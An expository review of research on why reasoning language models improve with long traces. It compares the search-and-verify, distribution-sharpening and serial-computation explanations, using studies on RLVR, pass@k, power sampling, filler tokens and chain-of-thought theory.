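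Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain the method in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. The program first computes an approximate strategy for the whole game. During play, it repeatedly computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the game. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), this took too much computation in the first half of a hand, so Libratus looked up a strategy computed in advance.

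*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search more systematically. Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns from games against itself and uses a tree search to choose moves. He then varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions.

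On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the program hardly searched at all. Jones had expected improvements through search during play to take much less compute than improvements through training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

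Brown cites this result as a reason to expect the same from language models, though he rounds the exchange rate to ten for ten. The comparison is limited because a Hex program can compute the exact result of every move it considers and determine with certainty who has won, while a language model working on an essay or a medical question has nothing comparable. Each network's strength in Hex also levelled off as the search grew. And the search methods were specific to their games. Brown points out that the tree search that worked for Go does not work for poker, and DeepSeek had trouble applying it to language. In Brown's view, o1 is new in that the same way of thinking for longer works across many subjects.

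### Learning with and without a verifier

A model could also learn to search by copying. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of training methods. Verifier-free methods train a model to imitate successful traces from an expert, which may be a person, a search program or a stronger model. Verifier-based methods label the model's own traces as correct or incorrect, then use the labels for reinforcement learning or to train a verifier that selects answers. The term "verifier-free" describes only the data the model is trained on, since someone may still have used a check to select the successful traces.

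Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, verifier-based methods have an advantage of at least order √H, where H is the number of tokens a model may use on a problem. They score a trace 0 for each token before it reaches the correct solution and 1 for each token afterwards, so a trace scores higher the earlier it reaches the solution and gets 0 if it never does. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a trace that reaches the solution after 3,000 scores about 7,000.

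Let n be the number of training traces. Compared with the best expert that stays close to the base model, the two kinds of method fall short by these amounts, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- verifier-free: at least H/√n in the worst case
- verifier-based: at most H/n

If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall is about √H and the second stays constant. When H and n are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1. Quadrupling both H and n roughly doubles the difference.

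The √H advantage is in units of this score, not percentage points of accuracy, and the maximum score also grows with H. An advantage of √H therefore shrinks as a share of the maximum, from 1% at 10,000 tokens (an advantage of 100) to 0.5% at 40,000 (an advantage of 200). Since the theorem gives a minimum, the real advantage may be larger. Setlur and colleagues also argue that, with large budgets, most of the advantage must come from solving more problems, because solving the same ones faster can add only a limited amount.

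The proof requires the base model's traces to be heterogeneous, which here means that they vary widely in how quickly they reach a correct answer. An imitator then has to copy a mixture of direct and roundabout solutions without being told which are better. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing traces that score clearly above its own average, a condition called anti-concentration. Otherwise, there would be no good traces for the labels to identify.

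As Setlur and colleagues state, their proof does not assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that a signal of correctness helps a model learn to use long traces, but it is not evidence that the model can check its own work while it answers.

The team tested the prediction on the MATH benchmark with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared best-of-N using a trained verifier with a verifier-free method that imitated traces in which some wrong solutions came before a correct one. Best-of-N reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the test-time compute, and its lead grew as the team increased the token budget and training data together. On problems where the model's traces varied little, imitation did better by about 2 points. The team ran full reinforcement learning only on a smaller artificial task, because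 running it on MATH would have taken too much compute, so the MATH results are more informative about choosing between answers than about search inside a trace.

### Training a model only to check

If reasoning models succeed because they check their work, training a model to check better should make it better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model with ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems, and rewarded another copy only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right.

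A program supplied the true verdicts. The team left out problems that the model always got wrong. They gave the model equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to judge, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens per response.

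| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens | Trained to check: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

On average, the models that had only learned to check solved about as many problems as those that had learned to solve, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the tokens. But on AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve. At the smallest size, matching ordinary training also took little improvement. With majority voting on 500 MATH problems, the untrained model scored 52.2%, compared with 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to check.

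Learning to solve did much less for checking, at least in the smaller models. Chen and colleagues asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The paper concludes that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in checking. This fits the smallest model, which barely improved, and the middle one, which got worse. But the largest model gained 4.4 points from learning to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to check. The asymmetry may therefore be limited to small models, but the team did not test any larger ones.

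Another experiment tested whether the models could recover from errors. The team took the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to check recovered much more often than the others, while the one trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained model. Models trained on both, alternating between solving and checking, beat those trained only to solve by 0.9 to 2.5 points on average.

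These results fit the search view well, but they have another possible explanation. A model often has to solve a competition problem again to judge whether 42 is the answer, so training it to check may partly be training it to solve. Sudoku would be a better test because a model can check a finished grid without solving the puzzle, but this study used only mathematics benchmarks.

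## The view that training only makes existing solutions more likely

RLVR can reinforce only solutions the model has already produced, so some researchers conclude that it adds hardly any new ones. They think the base model can already solve nearly every problem the reasoning model solves, but rarely does, and that training makes the correct solutions more frequent.

An early version of this view appears in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Reinforcement learning made the model's majority votes more accurate but did not raise its pass@k. The DeepSeek team suspected that training had only made correct responses the model could already give more likely, without improving its "fundamental capabilities".

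### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. Yang Yue told The Decoder that RLVR "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve".

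For mathematics, the team started with Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. On six benchmarks, it compared each model with a version trained by GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. It also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with images, most of which started from instruction-tuned models. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

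The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger trained models began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k increased.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same set:

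| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150.

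I think the claim that base models always win at large k is too strong. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on 500 MATH problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) later found that many published crossovers are not statistically reliable, although some are.

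Lucky guesses could also inflate pass@k. An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of these. One case was unclear, and the model had produced a valid solution for five of the other six. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

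The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

A third piece of evidence concerns the text itself. For two AIME problems, the team measured how well the base model predicted 16 of the trained model's responses, using perplexity:

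perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A lower perplexity means that the base model gives the text a higher probability. The trained model's responses scored about as low as the base model's most typical ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only two problems and because one very unlikely token barely changes the perplexity of a long response. If the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token response a probability of one in a million, the whole response becomes a million times less likely than if that token were certain, but the perplexity rises by only 1.4%.

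Yue and colleagues limit their claim to reinforcement learning. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled by training it to imitate R1's traces stayed well above its base model as k grew. Yue told The Decoder that OpenAI's models probably have such extra training too. In the same article, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that GSM8K and MATH are too narrow to show the limits of reinforcement learning.

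### How a model can lose a solution

Two problems are enough to show the effect. Suppose that training changes the chance of success per attempt as follows:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Problem B | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.997 | 0.5 |

The trained model can never solve B, and the base model moves ahead at the seventh attempt.

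Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how a model could lose the ability to solve B even though training never rewards a wrong answer. With groups of eight attempts, 85% of the groups for B contain no correct solution (0.98⁸), and for a problem with a 1% success rate the figure is 92%. These groups provide no training signal, but updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model's most common responses even more likely. The rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that trained models lose more problems than they gain at a given number of attempts.

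If this is right, more attempts per group should help. Yue and colleagues did get a somewhat higher pass@k with 32 attempts per group, but the base model's was still higher. That run was also shorter, which alone may have preserved pass@k. To check whether the trained model had become too predictable, they made its choice of tokens as random as the base model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

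### Sharpening without training

A simple way to sharpen a model is to raise each response's probability p to a power α and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

With α = 1 nothing changes, and larger values favour the most probable responses. Suppose that α is 4, a correct response has probability 0.3, and three wrong ones have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The correct response then rises to 0.0081 / 0.0175, or about 0.46. If it starts at 0.1 against three wrong responses at 0.3 each, it falls to 0.0001 / 0.0244, or about 0.004. Sharpening therefore helps when the correct response is already among the most probable, and hurts when wrong responses are more probable. It never reduces a probability to zero, so in the second case there is still a 65% chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, compared with near certainty before sharpening.

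Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice of token is, also favours probable text, but only one token at a time. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) treats this as a rough substitute for sharpening complete responses. The difference matters when an early choice limits what can follow. Suppose a response can start with *a*, which has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same ending, or *b*, which has probability 0.6 but splits evenly between two endings. Each complete response that starts with *b* then has probability 0.3. With α = 4, sharpening complete responses selects *a* 61% of the time. The matching low temperature selects it only 16% of the time, because that choice depends only on the probabilities of the openings.

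Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, whose paper contains a similar example, tested whether sharpening a base model without any training could match GRPO. A program cannot add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so they used an approximation called power sampling. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

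min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

Here q is the chance of getting one version by rewriting the other. The program repeats this ten times before the model writes the next block. It needs no correct answers or outside verifier, but on MATH problems it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives the accuracy of a single final answer with α = 4. Karan and Du used GRPO models trained only on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

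| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH. But a low temperature alone recovered 67%, so much of the apparent gain from training came from sampling the base model too randomly. The results for Phi-3.5-mini look more impressive than they are, because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH and made it worse at programming. Responses to MATH problems also averaged under 700 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about traces as long as R1's. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*,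 Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later found no consistent gain from power sampling on harder AIME problems.

Power sampling kept the base model's pass@k at large k, while GRPO's pass@k levelled off. A method can therefore raise pass@1 without losing solutions. GRPO's responses clustered more tightly around the base model's most probable ones, so GRPO may sharpen that model's distribution too much.

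The method is also a form of search, despite its name. It generates candidate text, compares versions and replaces some of them, using the model's own probabilities as the verifier. Karan and Du's results support the claim that the base model can already produce the solutions, but the method still needed search to find them.

### Learning when to use existing skills

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about the steps within a trace. It argues that base models already have skills such as checking a result or backtracking, and that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use these skills.

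They first sorted sentences from reasoning traces into categories, based on the numbers (activations) that the network computes as it processes each sentence. For each category, they then found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a base model write that kind of sentence when added to its activations. Finally, they had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text and determined which vector to add and when.

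In a 2026 revision, the team tested this on four models trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the combination closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, though it steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. In a check on two of the models, choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the base model worse. For four distilled models, the combination closed only about 8% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation changes the skills themselves, although they note that their method may just be worse at finding the right vectors for those models.

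The average for the models trained with reinforcement learning combines very different results for small and large models. On the two harder problem sets, the combination closed at least 83% of the gap for the two smallest models but only 49% to 60% for the two largest. The team also fitted the vectors to text written by the reasoning models, so the vectors may contain some of what those models learned in training.

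A base model can have all the skills a solution requires and still be very unlikely to produce it. Suppose a solution requires the right kind of step at 20 points, and the base model chooses correctly half the time at each. About one attempt in a million will succeed, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the chance of choosing correctly to 95% at each point, the model succeeds 36% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' test, the trained model has gained a new solution, even though it has learned only when to use skills it already had.

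### Why a more likely solution is still worth having

People who hold this view can accept that the gain is useful. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value. Someone who gives problem B to the base model needs 50 attempts on average and a way to recognise the correct one. For a user who has no verifier and asks once, the relevant result is the improvement from 10.2% to 28.3% on Omni-MATH.

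Under this view, training also has a lot of room to improve. Yue and colleagues subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, and on Omni-MATH problems the difference was over 40 points for all six algorithms. A method that closed this gap would make models far more useful without adding new solutions.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured what users actually gain. The study compares 20 models with the versions they had before reinforcement learning, all of which were already reasoning models. On physics problems, at the token limit used in training, pass@1 rose by 4.6 points on average:

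- 1.7 points came from finishing within the limit more often.
- 2.6 points came from being right more often after finishing.
- 0.3 points came from problems that the earlier model had got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

The first two are real improvements for anyone who has no verifier and can run only a few attempts. In formal mathematics, however, a proof checker can pick out one valid proof from a thousand attempts. A user who can run that many attempts may be better off with the base model, because the trained model no longer solves problem B.

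## The view that the gain comes from longer computation

Another explanation of the gain is that a trace lets the model carry out more steps before it answers. A base model may rarely give the right answer because it favours other answers, but some problems take more steps than a model can carry out before it has to produce a token. A model that answers these problems at once can do little better than guess. On this view, the model can benefit from a trace without considering alternatives or checking anything.

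### Following pointers

Suppose that eight boxes each contain the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Someone who starts at box 3 and follows the numbers six times visits boxes 5, 2, 7, 6, 1 and 4. Only one move is possible at each step, so there is nothing to search. The task is hard because each lookup needs the result of the one before.

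A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every position can collect information that the layer below computed at earlier positions. For example, one layer can look up what is in box 3, and a later layer can use the result to look in box 5. With L layers, information passes through at most L such stages before the model produces a token. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on at once but does not add layers.

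Writing down each number removes this limit. Once the model has written "5", that number is part of the input to the next pass, which starts again at the first layer, and the model only has to look in box 5. The same network can therefore do one lookup for each number it writes, whether it writes six or 600.

A single pass can do better than one lookup per layer, because each layer works on all the boxes at once. One layer could work out where two moves lead from every box, the next where four moves lead, and the next where eight do. Ten such layers would cover 1,024 moves, but a long enough chain still exceeds what a single pass can follow.

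Composing permutations has the same structure. The task is to apply a list of rearrangements one after another and give the overall result. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to do this with a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, a two-layer model could track the result for about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110. The range grew faster than the number of layers, as expected if each layer combines several rearrangements in parallel. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were always right, even on lists of 128.

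### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
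| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including composing permutations |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve using gates that can take a majority vote over their inputs. These circuits can perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where log n steps would help.

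The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalising activations. The claim that writing intermediate steps adds power also depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory, for example that fixed-depth circuits cannot simulate every finite-state machine.

Li, Liu and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) assumes that the network stores each value in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without written steps, such a transformer cannot even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, the model writes each gate's output as one token, which later gates can use. The token's position determines which gate to compute, attention fetches that gate's two inputs, and the rest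 of the network computes the output.

Their proof also explains why a very short trace adds so little. A trace of about log n tokens has only polynomially many possible versions, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

Li and colleagues then trained models to compose permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance level for five options. To test whether written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in. Those models did not solve the task well either. The same training was enough for addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, on inputs of moderate length.

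The theorems do not determine how long a problem must be before a particular model runs out of layers. Li and colleagues also allow different weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths. In practice, a model can make a mistake at any written step. He and colleagues put the permutation task into words, as rotations of an object. Qwen3-32B with its full trace got 62% right with four rotations but 29% with eight, even though the prompt listed the effect of every rotation.

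### One long trace or many short ones

If a problem needs many steps in sequence, independent short attempts should be a poor substitute for one long attempt. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved this for a task on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The model gets two separate graphs of the same shape and has to determine which of two targets is connected to a given starting point, so a random guess is right half the time.

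One trace of polynomial length can solve every such problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many traces of fixed length does essentially no better than guessing. The proof assumes that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve everything a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. Voting adds only a little depth to such a circuit, so the whole procedure is still too shallow.

That theorem covers only traces whose length stays fixed as the graph grows. For longer traces, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. In the simplest case, each graph is a single line of L links. A trace with L − 1 lookups always finds the answer, while one with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. For a line of 100 links, these thresholds are 99 and 49 lookups. Nobody has proved that transformers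 must work this way, but the team found a similar threshold in large reasoning models, below which majority voting was ineffective.

A second kind of graph, the bridge graph, has a series of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the model cannot tell in advance which is shorter. If the short routes have l links, a trace with slightly more than 2ld lookups will almost certainly succeed when d is large. With a budget clearly below 1.5ld, an attempt succeeds only if it happens to choose the short route at many junctions, and the number of attempts needed for a useful vote grows exponentially with d.

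The team trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. At a depth of five, a model trained on the traces of a depth-first search, which follows one route and backs up when it gets stuck, solved every problem. A model trained to write only the shortest path never produced a valid path. Choosing at random at each junction finds the shortest path once in 3 × 4⁴ = 768 attempts. Even with a perfect verifier, random guessing would need over 500 attempts for a 50% chance of success, and each further level of depth would multiply that number by four.

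### Do meaningless tokens help?

If a trace helps by adding computation, perhaps its content does not matter and a row of dots would work as well. In theory, dots can help only with some problems, because they add parallel computation but no sequential steps. The model can compute something at each dot's position, but the dots are the same whatever it computes, so they cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

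*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test that replaced the written reasoning with dots, up to as many as the longest trace had tokens. Models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from this filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small transformer could learn to use it. The task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. The model was always right with dots and failed without them. This task suits filler because each dot can handle one pair of items, independently of the others. The model learned to use dots only from worked examples with that parallel structure, not from examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

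Newer models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler gave Claude Opus 4.5 about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. The effect can be much larger on short calculations. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek-V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

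Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values of the calculation from the model's activations at the dot positions. Replacing these activations with ones from a similar problem changed the answer 35% of the time, but produced the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. The values formed in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as they do when the model answers immediately. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread the computation of one pass over more positions, which fits the theory.

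Filler did not help on the permutation task. He and colleagues took the models that were always right with written steps and replaced those steps with filler. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance.

### Training on traces from other problems

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested whether a model has to learn from traces that make sense. They trained transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. In a second dataset, they shuffled the traces among the problems, so each maze had a correct solution but a search trace from a different maze.

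| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with scattered walls |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | not given |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces and solutions | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Each column gives accuracy on new mazes of the kind used in training. The models trained on swapped traces were more accurate in both cases, although none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. On mazes with scattered walls, the model trained on correct traces improved from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

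These results suggest that a trace need not be a real search to be useful, but they don't show that it supplied serial computation. A record of the wrong maze contains no intermediate results for the right one, so it probably works as filler. The model can also compute step by step while writing the solution, which is itself a sequence of moves. Training examples with traces contain far more text than solutions alone, which may account for part of the gain over the first row. The models had only about 380 million parameters and learned a single task, though Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they further trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model.

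### Changing the trace of a trained reasoning model

Large reasoning models have not been trained on swapped traces, and they perform badly when given them. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They cut each trace off at various points, put the part before the cut back into the prompt, and made the model answer with a single letter. As controls, they used other text with the same number of tokens. The table compares the results at full length with those for no trace.

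| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length and a reasoning style therefore account for little or none of the gain in these models. But a full trace usually states the answer, so part of the benefit may come from copying it. To measure how often this could happen, He et al. kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024. The model got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of the halves. Shuffling the sentences of a full trace lowered scores by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Experiments on finished traces thus show more about where the answer is than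 about how the model reached it. The same results would be expected if the gain came from search.

A more informative test removes parts of the reasoning but keeps the intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did this for multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises the idea, describing a trace as the stored state of a computation rather than an explanation in English. In the pointer example, the model needs "5, 2, 7, 6, 1" but not the words "so next I open box 5".

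### Reasoning without text

If a trace only has to carry state from one pass to the next, that state need not be words. A model normally reduces the activations at the end of a pass to a single token. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes latent reasoning, in which the model instead feeds a vector of these activations back in as the next input, repeats this several times, and returns to text only for the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares two ways to train such a model. COCONUT replaces the written steps with vectors a few at a time, while CODI trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

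Whether latent reasoning matches written reasoning depends on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using a single vector per number worked better than written digits for multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse for dynamic programming problems with larger numbers. He et al. point out that latent reasoning escapes the limit of a single pass only if the number of repetitions grows with the size of the problem, because a fixed number is equivalent to a deeper network.

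### How this differs from the search view

On the search view, a trace should help when candidate answers are easy to check. If the gain comes from longer computation, a trace should help whenever each step depends on the one before, even if there are no candidate answers to check. The permutation experiments confirm this for small transformers, where writing out the steps raised accuracy from chance to perfect without any search. Such problems should also have a minimum trace length that grows with their size. If the trace is shorter than that, a verifier can only select answers that are correct by chance.

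Beyond that minimum, more text does not always help. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) compared several traces for the same question and found that the shortest was correct more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics benchmarks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found AIME problems on which R1's accuracy first rose with trace length and then fell. A very long trace may be a sign that the model is stuck.

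This view's weak point is that one-shot models can write out steps too. GPT-4o wrote far less than R1 on the same competition problems, but the theorems apply equally to both and don't explain why GPT-4o should stop so early. Explaining the gain also requires the claim that training teaches a model to use a longer trace. Mirtaheri and colleagues observed this on a small scale. They took a model that wrote short paths through bridge graphs of depth three and repeatedly trained it on its own traces that passed a check. After four rounds, the share of valid traces rose from 21% to 92%, and the traces became longer.

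Some of the model's successful traces backed out of dead ends, which none of its original training examples did. Both views are right here, because a search that uses its earlier failures is also a long serial computation. This doesn't require text, since *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) reports backtracking in a latent model. But search doesn't always need a long computation, because it can consist of hundreds of short, independent attempts checked by a verifier. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), COCONUT's vectors can even represent several paths at once, which lets the model explore them in parallel.

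## Do checking and revising produce the correct answers?

A model can check its work before or after it has a complete answer. If it is asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x, squaring both sides gives the roots 3 and −2, but only 3 satisfies the original equation. The model may test both roots before adding them, so the wrong sum, 1, never appears in the trace. Or it may write down 1, test the roots afterwards and replace 1 with 3. Both count as search, but a study that tracks only complete candidate answers will miss the first case.

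Researchers can remove revisions, force them, or count how often they help. The three views predict different results:

| View | Revisions removed | Revisions forced | Revisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and checking | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy rises if the model can check its work | Many wrong candidates become right |
| Sharpening | Accuracy barely falls | Accuracy barely changes | Most revisions confirm the first candidate |
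| Longer computation | Accuracy falls if the model still had steps to do | Accuracy rises if the model answered too early | The number of steps matters more than the number of revisions |

### How often the answer changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked candidate answers in the traces of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Another language model read each trace and marked every line that gave an answer or left only a trivial step to reach one, such as adding two known numbers. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer.

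In over 90% of cases, the text between one candidate answer and the next only confirmed the earlier answer. The share of cases where it corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure overstates the case against revision, because most first candidates were already right and left nothing to correct. The share of errors that later text removed is more informative, and it varies greatly with difficulty:

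| Model and benchmark | First candidate | Final answer | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, the easier benchmark, later text removed two thirds of the errors, although some of these may be lines that the marking model mistook for answers. It removed almost none on AIME 2024, where reasoning models have some of their largest leads over one-shot models. The models also revised more on MATH-500, where they had less need to. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace there, but only 4.3 on AIME 2024.

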